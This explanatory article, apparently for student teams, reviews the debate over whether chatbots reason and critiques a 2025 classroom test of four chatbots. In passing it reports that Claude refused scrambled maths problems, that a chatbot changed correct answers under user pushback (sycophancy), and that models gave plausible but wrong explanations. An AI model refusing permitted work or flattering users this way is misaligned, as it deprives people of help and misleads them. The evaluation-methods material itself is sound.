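# Can chatbots reason? How student teams can design and score a fair test

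## What does it mean to ask whether a chatbot reasons?

A chatbot is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies to messages in ordinary language. Ever since chatbots began to answer riddles, exam questions and logic problems correctly, researchers and users have argued about whether they reason or reproduce answers to problems that look similar. To reason here means, roughly, to work out an answer from the facts of the problem. The two or three puzzles that many people try rarely settle the question, because a chatbot can arrive at a right or wrong answer in several different ways. A better test requires some knowledge of how a chatbot produces its replies, and a claim about the chatbot narrow enough that the test could prove it wrong.

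### What is behind the chat window

Every chatbot relies on a language model, a very large mathematical function that developers fit to an enormous amount of text. Given a passage, the function calculates a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the function again, building the reply one token at a time. The passage can be long. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) puts its length at roughly 3,000 tokens for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

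A user never interacts with the model alone. The company that runs the chatbot puts hidden instructions before each conversation, and these affect the answers. Researchers also add instructions, but openly. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) began their mathematics tests by telling each model that it was a helpful maths assistant and should reason step by step. Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the text the model works from. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) credits the basic technique to work from 2020, which showed that retrieved passages make answers more accurate on tasks that require knowledge. Some products also have a memory, which carries notes from old conversations into new ones. Search and memory can interfere with a puzzle test, because the chatbot may find a page that explains the puzzle or still have a correction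 from an earlier conversation.

Reasoning mode is a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It grew out of a 2022 discovery that models do better at arithmetic, common sense and symbol puzzles when the prompt leads them through such steps. Developers later trained models to work this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and something outside the model checks them (an answer key, a software test, a proof checker, or a second model trained to judge). Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This matters to the argument over reasoning because a model trained this way has learned from more than imitating text.

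### Three ways to get 408

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for 17 times 24 and it correctly replies 408. It may have recalled the answer from its training text. It may have seen thousands of similar multiplications and interpolated between them to a number of about the right size with a plausible last digit. Or it may have learned something that works as a general procedure, a version of long multiplication that would handle any two numbers. The reply looks the same in each case. The questioner can tell the difference only by trying numbers that are unlikely to have been multiplied in print, because the chatbot can't recall those answers and interpolation starts to give wrong ones.

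Reasoning has no agreed definition, but *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of research on where models go wrong, gives a workable one: drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge. For example, someone reasons when they know that the museum shuts at five and the bus arrives at half past five, and conclude that the trip is pointless. The survey distinguishes this everyday, informal reasoning from formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, as in algebra or computer code, and from embodied reasoning, which depends on acting in a physical space.

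Pattern matching means answering a problem based on its resemblance to familiar ones, without working out what this one requires. For example, a person who is asked whether a kilo of steel or two kilos of feathers is heavier, and replies "they weigh the same", has matched the question to the pattern of an old riddle.

Contamination means that a test question, or a close variant of it, appeared in the text a model was trained on. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares it to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask may have learned something about the candidate's analytical skill, but interviewers now mostly learn whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

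Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a teacher reads out a spelling test in a noisy hall, the test has low construct validity because the marks depend partly on hearing.

The last pair of terms is performance, what a system scores on a test, and competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A system can score badly despite having the ability, or score well without it. Melanie Mitchell gives the standard example from infant psychology in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay from a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they do not know it still exists. Many later psychologists think the babies do know, but fail to search because they forget or cannot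 coordinate the movements. Similarly, when Golikov and colleagues gave chatbots scrambled mathematics problems, Claude refused many of them. A refusal gets no marks because it contains no correct answer, but we can't tell from it whether the model could have done the mathematics.

### From "can it reason?" to a claim that could fail

The question "can it reason?" is not testable as it stands, because no result would force anyone to change their answer. Someone who believes a chatbot can reason can blame any failure on a badly worded question, and a sceptic can attribute any success to the training data. Student teams can make the question testable by picking one thing that reasoning should produce and checking whether it appears. For example, they can check whether the chatbot's answer changes when the relevant fact changes.

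*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) illustrates this with two scenarios. In the first, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In the second, the soup is on the table. Changing that one word reverses the correct answer, because soup on a table keeps cooling even when the stove is on. A system that has merely linked "soup" and "stove" with "warmer" gets the stove version right and the table version wrong, so it would get full marks on a test that used only the stove version. Two questions that differ in one detail, chosen so that the correct answer changes, are a matched pair.

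If a chatbot reasons, its answer should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Golikov and colleagues treat this as a mark of robust reasoning. They took problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words, wrote the question in a zigzag across a grid, or swapped words for arbitrary labels. Each time, they also told the model how to undo the disguise. Failures here would belong to a type that Song and colleagues describe as easy to overlook, in which a model does well on a task but its success proves unstable.

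Both claims are much narrower than "it reasons". They could be true of a chatbot when the subject is soup and false when it is train timetables. But a test can show either claim to be false, and people who disagree about what thought is can still agree on the result.

### What the disagreement is about

Kambhampati holds that language models do not reason or plan "as normally understood" but instead perform "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored in it, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from fragments of its training text, so it may produce an apt answer to a question that appears nowhere in that text. Kambhampati argues that people mistake this for working the answer out. His evidence came from planning problems such as Blocks World, in which the solver must find a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks.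 GPT-4 solved about 30% of them. When his group disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the logic of the problems, GPT-4's performance collapsed, although ordinary planning software has no trouble with the same disguise.

That was GPT-4, and the evidence has shifted since. The disguises used by Golikov and colleagues, some of which also rename things, cut the average accuracy of openly downloadable models by up to 54%. Leaving aside Claude's refusals, the leading commercial models largely kept their accuracy. So the argument from fragility still applies to some models but is much weaker for the best ones. In *(How) Do reasoning models reason?* (2025), Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam turn to models with a reasoning mode, setting out what they see as the sources of these models' power and the misconceptions about them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning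 Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati calls the written steps "mumblings", and his laboratory found that replacing a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal task. This is a good reason to distrust the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. It is a weaker reason to think that the model did no reasoning, since it might have reasoned without leaving a trace in the words.

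Mitchell doubts the tests more than the machines. AI companies advertise their models by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and she argues that these scores rarely predict how a model does in the real world. Scores can be inflated by contamination, approximate retrieval, and shortcuts, which are accidental features of the questions that give the answer away. She and Martha Lewis followed up a 2023 report that GPT-3 equalled or beat people at several kinds of analogy. A typical question was "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet, or replaced its letters with symbols, and explained the new order to the solver. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Mitchell does not conclude that machines cannot reason. She wants AI researchers to adopt the habits of psychologists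 who study babies and animals, and offers six principles for doing so.

Studdiford and Lupyan challenge an assumption that sceptics tend to share, that machines match patterns instead of doing what people do. They gave 142 people and 46 models 433 short everyday scenarios like the one about the soup, each with two possible answers. The people got 71% right. They made many of the errors that sceptics hold against chatbots, and often the same ones as the models. For example, both people and models did well with soup on the stove and badly with soup on the table. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the people's errors, because a second group of participants tended to repeat their errors when asked the same question again, and would write out justifications for them.

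People's answers to the table question seem to depend on whether they associate what is on the table with a stove. With coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but with stew, which is more closely associated with stoves, fewer than 1% did. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that their problems contain some ambiguity, and people may assume that the stove was mentioned for a reason and imagine the soup on it. But that assumption should affect answers in the same way whatever is on the table, so it doesn't explain the difference between coffee and stew.

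Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the components that govern how earlier words influence the next one. They sorted each model's heads into those that respond mainly to the particular objects in a scenario and those that respond to its abstract structure. Switching off the object-sensitive heads quickly destroyed the resemblance between the model's answers and people's, while switching off the structure-sensitive heads did less damage than switching off heads at random. They conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that anyone who says chatbots don't reason on these grounds would have to say the same of humans. This conclusion fits the mid-range models best. The top scorers, DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, made fewer of the mistakes people make and resembled people less, and Studdiford and Lupyan decline to say what goes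 on inside them.

A more cautious view is that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. A chatbot may answer erratically because it has a sound underlying ability that shows only some of the time, or steadily because its special-purpose associations happen to cover every case in the test. Studdiford and Lupyan accept both points, so they went on to examine attention heads. Song and colleagues leave the question of human-like reasoning open, and note that researchers mostly judge models by their outputs because the internals remain obscure. People who test a commercial chatbot through its chat window can't inspect its internals. They can establish how it answers, and should word their conclusions accordingly.

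### Theorems and soup

The strongest models have meanwhile done things that are hard to describe as retrieval of any kind. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture in computer science. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the solver must decide whether any setting of *n* yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of three named variables to take a stated value. As Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis was that every method needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed number *c* above zero, so the work multiplies as variables are added. OpenAI's algorithm brings the exponent down to the order of $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. The factor beside *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows,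 so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c* above zero. An internal research version of Claude found the other refutation, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler argument for the same conclusion in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

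The same thing happened in mathematics. On September 8 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three more results. Mathematicians working with heavy AI assistance had proved that two sets of fluid equations can break down with no outside force acting on the fluid, and Levent Alpöge had used an internal AI model to produce an enormous Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Fortnow's own record shows how quickly claims about what AI cannot do can become outdated. In 2022 he wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic and that software able to fill in the details of his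 proofs was a long way off. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself in under five years.

No training text contained an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, so recall cannot explain the result, and it would count as "interpolation" only in a very broad sense of the word. Kambhampati's position partly accommodates such cases, because he has always allowed that models are good at generating ideas, provided that something reliable outside the model checks them. A Lean proof is about as reliable as a check can be.

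Yet some models answer that the soup on the table gets warmer, and in February 2026 a question about a car wash spread online because chatbots were failing it. These failures and the theorems don't cancel each other out. The Claude model that refuted the hypothesis was an internal one, and the chatbot on a student's laptop may be a smaller model with reasoning mode off. A proof is also a single success, so it doesn't provide a failure rate. A person who relies on a chatbot for everyday questions needs to know how often it is wrong, and has no proof checker to catch the errors. Nor does skill at formal reasoning guarantee skill at informal reasoning. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) add in *After Math* that even a formally certified proof may leave mathematicians without an understanding of why the theorem is true.

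An everyday failure is just as local, since it comes from one model, given one wording and one set of hidden instructions, and the next release may not repeat it. People fail the soup question too. A small team can find out, for example, whether a named chatbot changes its answer when the relevant fact changes. They would test it on a given date, with search off and reasoning mode on, using a few dozen questions of one kind that it is unlikely to have seen before.

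## What did student teams find when they tested four chatbots?

In autumn 2025, students at George Mason University in Virginia wrote their own reasoning questions and put them to four popular chatbots. In *Can Consumer Chatbots Reason?* (2025), Shehu, Ababu and colleagues reported that the best chatbot got about 86% of the answers right and the worst about 73%. The experiment shows that people without technical training can design and run such a test, but it is much weaker evidence about which chatbot reasons best.

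The test was the midterm assignment in UNIV 182, an introduction to AI for students of any subject. Amarda Shehu, a professor of computer science, designed and taught the course, and the paper's other 36 authors are students who took it. According to *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026), a later account of the whole course, enrolment began at 40 and settled at 38, and 36 students handed in the midterm. More than 80% came from outside science and engineering, and most had never written code. By the midterm, though, they had attended lectures on how language models work and had trained simple image classifiers. They also planned their tests in class, where Shehu went from team to team and pointed out overly familiar questions and uneven comparisons.

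### How the teams ran the test

Each team had to come up with ten reasoning tasks that would stretch the chatbots. It put them to the free versions, as of October 2025, of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok (made by Elon Musk's company xAI) and Perplexity, which searches the web and cites pages in its replies. To help students who had never designed an experiment, Shehu suggested six categories of task. They draw on the ideas behind the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Here is each category with one of the students' questions, slightly shortened:

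- **Pattern completion.** What comes next in 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16? (22, because the steps grow by one each time.)
- **Transformation rules.** Replace each vowel with the next vowel. What does "code" become? ("Cudi".)
- **Spatial and visual reasoning.** A robot in the centre of a five-by-five grid faces down. Each turn, it moves forward one tile and turns right. Where is it after three turns? (One tile left of the centre.)
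- **Counting and quantitative reasoning.** If today is Monday, what day will it be in 100 days? (Wednesday.)
- **Relational and logical reasoning.** Every student taller than Sam likes maths. Alex likes maths. Is Alex taller than Sam? (There is no way to tell.)
- **Analogical reasoning.** Oar is to tree as quill is to what? (Feather or bird, depending on how one reads the first pair.)

The instructions warned students that chatbots already handle simple examples of each kind, and encouraged them to add less obvious rules, extra steps or conditions that interact. In Shehu's later account, each team instead chose one domain from a list of four. The first paper is probably the better record, since it prints 106 of the students' questions sorted under the six headings.

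Every team gave all four chatbots the same wording and recorded each question, answer and explanation. When a chatbot gave only an answer, the students asked a follow-up such as "Show me your reasoning". They marked the answer and the explanation separately, an idea that Shehu took from Melanie Mitchell's work on ARC puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it was right under the meaning the team had intended. An explanation counted as valid if it was logically sound, kept to the question's rules and agreed with the answer. Shehu and colleagues call this explanation validity. For example, if a chatbot correctly turned "code" into "cudi" but explained that it had moved every letter forward by one, it would earn the mark for the answer but not the mark for the explanation.

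### The scores and the spread between teams

The headline figures cover 320 responses, which eight teams collected by putting 80 questions to four chatbots. The table below gives each team's percentages, with the answer score first and the explanation score second. The first eight rows are in descending order of average answer score. The last three rows are submissions that the headline averages exclude.

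| Team | GPT-5 (ChatGPT) | Claude | Grok | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte Me | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 | 90 / 80 |
| Tool Tasks | 90 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 85 / 80 |
| Team 2 | 100 / 95 | 60 / 60 | 100 / 90 | 90 / 100 |
| Team 5 | 100 / 60 | 80 / 40 | 90 / 70 | 70 / 30 |
| Team DeMarco | 80 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 70 / 70 |
| Cookie Cutters | 70 / 70 | 80 / 90 | 80 / 80 | 80 / 70 |
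| Reason Rangers | 90 / 90 | 80 / 80 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 60 |
| Error…Data Not Found | 60 / 60 | 80 / 80 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 |
| **Average of these eight** | **86.2 / 81.2** | **83.8 / 80.0** | **82.5 / 77.5** | **73.1 / 66.2** |
| EduVerse Squad | 90 / 70 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 80 |
| Team One | 90 / 80 | not tested | 80 / 70 | 80 / 70 |
| Carter Jones | 80 / – | 90 / – | 50 / – | 70 / – |

Percentages with a decimal place make the differences look more precise than they are. Out of 80 questions, GPT-5 answered 69 correctly (86.2%), Claude 67 (83.8%) and Grok 66 (82.5%). Perplexity's total comes to 58.5 because Tool Tasks scored it at 85% on ten questions, which requires a half mark. GPT-5 therefore led Grok by three answers and Claude by only two. Marking a couple of ambiguous questions differently could erase its lead over Claude, and a sample this small also has a large margin of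 error.

Scores varied far more between teams than between chatbots. Averaged over the four chatbots, the answer score was 97.5% for Byte Me and 57.5% for Error…Data Not Found, a difference of 40 points, while the best and worst chatbots were 13 points apart. The chatbots' ranking also changed from team to team. GPT-5 came first on its own for only two of the eight teams, and it came last for Cookie Cutters. Claude scored lowest for Team 2, with 60%, and highest for Error…Data Not Found, with 80%.

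Shehu and colleagues suggest three reasons for the spread: the teams asked different questions, small changes of wording affect what chatbots do, and the teams marked to different standards. All three are plausible, but the design can't separate them. Each team wrote its own questions and marked its own responses, so a low score may come from hard questions, strict marking or both. Even a few shared questions would have helped, because a team that gave unusually low marks on those was probably marking strictly.

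### Which teams count?

Shehu and colleagues report two different sets of averages. The set in the abstract covers eight teams. In the body of the paper, they also say they will present results from eight teams, but the table of averages that follows covers ten, or nine for Claude, and every answer score in it is slightly higher than in the abstract.

Recalculating the second set from the individual team scores reproduces every average, standard deviation and range. Leaving out the three submissions at the bottom of the table above also reproduces the abstract's figures exactly. Two of these omissions have an obvious reason, since Carter Jones gave no marks for explanations and Team One tested Google's Gemini instead of Claude. The omission of EduVerse Squad is harder to explain, because it marked both answers and explanations for all four chatbots, which is the stated condition for inclusion.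 Shehu and colleagues give no reason for it, but perhaps they added the team late and forgot to update the abstract.

The choice of teams changes the average answer scores as follows. The last two rows are recalculations from the team scores.

| Teams counted | GPT-5 | Claude | Grok | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, as in the abstract | 86.2 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| Ten (nine for Claude), as in the body | 87.0 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
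| The nine that meet the stated condition | 86.7 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 |
| All ten that marked answers from all four chatbots | 86.0 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 75.5 |

Across the nine teams that meet the condition, GPT-5 got 78 of 90 answers right, Claude 77 and Grok 76. If we add Carter Jones, whose answer marks are usable, GPT-5 and Claude tie at 86 out of 100. The experiment therefore gives no reason to rank GPT-5 above Claude, and only weak reason to rank either above Grok. There is stronger evidence for ranking Perplexity last, since it comes last in every count and its answers scored lower than GPT-5's in nine of the eleven submissions. This holds only for these questions and markers.

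It is also somewhat unclear which models the students tested. Claude is called "Claude 4.5" in the abstract and "Claude 4" in the body, and neither name identifies a single model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the company's models and their retirement dates, includes Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, all available by the end of October 2025. "GPT-5" is uncertain because some replies may have come from a lesser model, GPT-5 mini. According to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), free users at the August launch could send GPT-5 ten messages every five hours before the chat switched to GPT-5 mini. In many teams, one student handled all the questions for a given chatbot. If the limit still applied in October, a student who asked ten questions and one follow-up in a single sitting would have got the eleventh reply from GPT-5 mini.

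### How often did a right answer come with a bad explanation?

The finding that Shehu and colleagues stress most is that chatbots frequently gave explanations that sounded right but were wrong. The averages seem to support this, since every chatbot scored lower on explanations than on answers. In the eight-team figures, the gap ranges from 3.8 points for Claude to 6.9 for Perplexity.

Most of that gap comes from one team. Team 5 gave GPT-5 100% for its answers and 60% for its explanations, and also scored Claude and Perplexity 40 points lower on explanations. Without Team 5, GPT-5 averages 84.3% on both measures, and Claude does slightly better on explanations (85.7%) than on answers (84.3%). Two of the eight teams, Reason Rangers and Error…Data Not Found, gave each chatbot the same score for answers and explanations. EduVerse Squad, which the abstract leaves out, found gaps of 20 to 40 points.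 Team 5 and EduVerse Squad either wrote questions that were unusually good at exposing bad explanations or marked explanations more strictly than the other teams.

A team may have found mismatches between answers and explanations even if the two percentages are equal, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out. A chatbot with 80% on both measures may have earned both marks on the same eight of ten questions, or it may have given two correct answers with bad explanations and two wrong answers with good ones. Telling these cases apart requires the marks for each question, but Shehu and colleagues publish only team totals.

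In three cases, a team scored a chatbot's explanations higher than its answers. Team 2 gave Perplexity 90% for answers and 100% for explanations, so it must have accepted the explanation for an answer it marked at least partly wrong. The paper's definition requires an explanation to be sound, follow the rules and agree with the answer, so an accepted explanation should almost never come with a wrong answer. The team may have given credit for stating the right rule even though the chatbot then misapplied it, or the question may have had a second defensible answer. Either way, the teams were not all using the definition the same way.

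The students documented cases in which a chatbot reached the right answer by inventing a rule or misreading a condition. There is no reason to doubt these cases, but we can't tell from these scores how common they were.

### What the failures looked like

The student teams found the chatbots dependable on short sums, simple sequences and tasks with explicit rules. They reported that the chatbots had more trouble with movement and rotation, patterns made of emojis, and text edits that took several steps. Sometimes a chatbot ignored a rule in the question or added one that wasn't there. At other times it restated the rule correctly but applied it wrongly, or handled a spatial rule in one format but failed when the students expressed the same rule in emojis.

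Several teams noticed this pattern independently, which makes it more credible. But Shehu and colleagues give no scores by category, so readers can't check how large the difference was. They also say students were most creative with spatial and multi-step tasks, so those questions may have been harder than the sums and sequences, for people as well as chatbots. The category labels are also loose, since three of the 16 questions listed under spatial and visual reasoning are really about geography, such as which country lies due east of Nashville. Weakness at spatial reasoning is therefore a reasonable guess from this experiment, and a team could test it properly by matching the questions for difficulty.

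One team reported that Claude would begin with a confident "I got this!", move on to "I don't understand", and produce long passages of apparent thinking without reaching a solution. Another team watched Grok call its own answer wrong and then repeat much the same steps, several times over. The students described this as Grok "fighting with itself" and concluded that text that looks like thinking doesn't prove that the chatbot is making progress. Kambhampati says much the same about the written steps of models with a reasoning mode.

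At least one team saw a chatbot change its answer when the user pushed back, a behavior known as sycophancy. Other teams saw a chatbot keep defending a wrong answer after a challenge. Challenging an answer tests something different from asking the original question, so a team should record the first reply and the response to the challenge separately.

The Tool Tasks team reported that accuracy fell as it asked more questions, especially for ChatGPT and Perplexity. This is plausible, because a long conversation gives a model more text that could confuse it, but the team's scores offer little support for it. ChatGPT scored 90% on ten questions, so it could have missed only one. The team also said that about half of the chatbots had trouble with an emoji puzzle, and ChatGPT and Perplexity were the two that lost marks. That puzzle alone could explain ChatGPT's decline. To test whether the number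 of questions mattered, the team would have had to ask the same questions in a different order or start a new conversation for each one.

One team described the chatbots as "good pattern followers, not reliable general thinkers". Ten questions are too few to support that conclusion. The best evidence for it in the students' reports is the emoji comparison, in which the chatbot was given the same rule in two formats and succeeded with only one. A few dozen such comparisons would make a much stronger case.

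### What the authors claim

Shehu and colleagues openly acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They describe the numbers as a summary of student marking and repeatedly warn against treating them as a ranking. They believe that claiming more would mislead readers and be both ethically and methodologically wrong. The abstract slightly undermines this advice by listing the four chatbots from best to worst, with scores to a tenth of a percentage point.

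They also report that in some teams several people scored the responses and discussed their disagreements, while in others one person did all the scoring. Each team devised its own scoring scheme, and the three rules did not require students to write down the accepted answers before testing. Shehu mentions in the later account that teams documented disagreements between scorers, but neither paper includes a measure of how often scorers agreed, so we can't tell how much of the spread comes from the scorers. For future classes, Shehu and colleagues recommend a shared scoring guide and a set of practice questions that everyone scores first.

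Using ordinary chat windows caused other problems. The teams couldn't control which version of a model they got, and features such as memory or web search may have been on. When students asked several questions in a row, earlier ones could influence later replies, and some follow-up requests contained hints or corrections. Some questions tested knowledge more than reasoning, which favors a chatbot that can look things up. These faults don't all shift the scores in the same direction, so they are hard to correct for.

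Shehu and colleagues claim that the assignment teaches students to evaluate AI. They offer it as a method other instructors can copy, along with the students' questions and some practical lessons. The best evidence for the teaching claim is in Shehu's later account. In an individual assignment after the midterm, students made something with AI and assessed the result, and 70% of them distinguished how polished the output seemed from whether it was any good. Shehu found almost none of this in their first homework. But only Shehu coded the work, there was no comparison group, and only the later assignment explicitly asked students to evaluate AI output. The students probably learned something useful, though it is hard to say how much came from the midterm.

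### The chatbots have changed since

The scores are for models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, less than seven weeks after Shehu and colleagues posted their paper. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users are now moving to GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic has withdrawn Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 from its service for developers, and it announced a new default model for its free plan in *Claude Sonnet 5*. Students who use the same two websites today will therefore test different models, and the 2025 scores don't show how well those models will do.

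Another class could still reuse the method, but it should be more careful about reusing the questions. All 106 have been online since December 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

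## What makes a question test reasoning rather than recall?

A chatbot will get a good reasoning question right if it reasons and will probably get it wrong if it doesn't. Many popular questions meet only one of these conditions. A chatbot can answer a famous riddle by repeating an answer from its training data, and it can reason soundly about a vague puzzle but still be marked wrong because the marker had a different answer in mind.

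A question that tests reasoning should meet four requirements. It should have one defensible answer, or a few that the team can list before testing. It should need no specialist knowledge, because otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the chatbot lacks a fact. Neither the question nor a close variant should be likely to appear in the training text. Finally, some chatbots should get it right and others wrong, since a question that they all pass or all fail can't show a difference between them.

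A team can judge the difficulty of its draft questions by trying them on a chatbot that won't be in the test. If the team used one of the test chatbots, it would be tempted to keep the questions that chatbot got wrong, which would unfairly lower the chatbot's score. Giving the drafts to two or three people also helps, because a question they disagree on often has more than one answer.

### Eight student questions, solved

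The 106 questions that Shehu and colleagues printed are good practice material, because they range from very good to unusable.

One of the best reasoning questions describes a cube with red, blue, green, yellow, white and black faces. Red is opposite green, blue is next to red, and blue is opposite yellow. If white is on the bottom, what colour is on top? Two pairs of opposite faces use up four colours, so white and black must be the third pair, and the top is black. No other answer is possible, and the solver needs to know only what a cube is. A small weakness is that black is the only colour the clues never mention, so a chatbot could pick it for that reason alone. A second version with blue on the bottom, for which the answer is yellow, would expose this shortcut.

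Another question describes five shelves of ten books, where every third book on each shelf is a hardcover, and asks how many hardcovers there are. Most people would count the third, sixth and ninth books on each shelf and get 15. Someone who starts with the first book would count the first, fourth, seventh and tenth, and get 20. Putting nine books on each shelf fixes the ambiguity, because both methods then give 15, but it also lets a solver divide 45 by three without thinking about shelves.

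A question might read, "No birds can swim. Penguins are birds. Can penguins swim?" The two statements imply that penguins can't swim, but real penguins can, so a marker could defend either answer. Adding "Assume that both statements are true" makes "no" the only correct answer. It also makes the question a fairly good test of reasoning, because the correct answer now contradicts the facts about penguins in the training text.

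In the students' question, a dot starts in the top left cell of a three-by-three grid and moves one cell to the right at each step, and the chatbot has to work out where it is after four steps. The dot reaches the right-hand edge after two steps, and the students haven't specified what happens next. It might leave the grid, stop at the edge, reappear at the left of the same row (which puts it in the top middle cell), or continue on the next row like a line of text (which puts it in the centre). Adding a sentence about what happens at the edge would give the question a single answer.

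A popular old matchstick puzzle asks you to move one match to make 6 + 4 = 4 true, and a chatbot that solves it may have read the answer. The puzzle also has more than one solution. If the digits look like those on a calculator, moving the middle match of the 6 to its upper right gives 0 + 4 = 4. Moving the upright match of the plus sign to the same place gives 8 − 4 = 4. If a 9 needs no match along the bottom, moving the lower left match of the 6 to the top of the last 4 gives 5 + 4 = 9. An answer key that listed only one of these would mark correct answers wrong.

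A chatbot could also use recall to find the next number in 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221, because the sequence is famous. Each number describes the digits of the one before it, so the answer is clearly 312211 (three ones, two twos, one one). Starting from 7 keeps the rule but makes the exact digits less familiar: 7, 17, 1117, 3117, 132117.

This kind of repair won't work for two of the questions. "Hot is to cold as socks are to ?" has no correct answer, because hot and cold are opposites and socks have no opposite. Someone could argue for shoes, gloves, sandals or bare feet. "What was the best, most exciting NFL game last weekend?" calls for an opinion about recent events. A team that wants a football question could make up four final scores and ask which game was closest.

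Passing this audit doesn't rule out recall, because a team can't search a commercial chatbot's training text. A team can get better evidence by asking several versions of a question and comparing the answers. It can change surface details and see whether the answer stays the same, change a relevant fact and see whether the answer changes as it should, or add steps and see where the chatbot begins to fail.

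### Changing the surface

The shuffled alphabets that Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave to GPT models are an early example of a surface change, though Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, had already tried an invented alphabet on GPT-3. One alphabet in Lewis and Mitchell (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, swaps b and u, so it begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. If "a u c d" changes to "a u c e", then "q r s t" should change to "q r s b", because b now follows t. In the ordinary alphabet, the answer would be "q r s u". The rule in both alphabets is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it.

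On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. Lewis and Mitchell also wrote harder problems with up to three complications, such as reversing the string or adding extra letters to it. With three complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 20%, and the choice of alphabet hardly affected scores. Problems this hard can't show whether people or models are robust to a change of alphabet, because scores are already too low to fall much.

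Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, objected that a shuffled alphabet adds a separate difficulty, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list and language models are bad at counting. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people. On this view, the models could make analogies all along, and researchers had mistaken poor performance on the earlier tests for a lack of that ability.

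Lewis and Mitchell had partly anticipated this. They asked the models separately for the letter before or after a given one in each alphabet, and the models were usually right. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because finding one letter is easier than finding several in the middle of a puzzle. Their experiment with number grids is more convincing. The solver has to fill a gap in a pattern of numbers, and the gap is normally at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, GPT-4 fell from 81% to 48%, while people rose from 72% to 77%. Moving the gap doesn't require the solver to count through a list, and GPT-4 could correctly locate the gap in all nine positions of a sample grid. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4 or to people, so GPT-4 could handle some changes.

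Those models are old and had no reasoning mode. With reasoning mode on, the disguises that Golikov and colleagues applied to mathematics problems lowered GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The remaining drop may have more to do with reading the text than with doing the mathematics. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 contest problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns.

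Student teams should prefer surface changes that would not make the question harder for a person, such as new names, different objects or a new order for the facts. In a multiple-choice question, they can swap the order of the options. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that GPT-4 solved 16 of 18 story problems when the correct option came first, but only 11 when it came second. A team that uses an unusual format should ask a separate question to check that the chatbot can read it.

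### Changing the fact that matters

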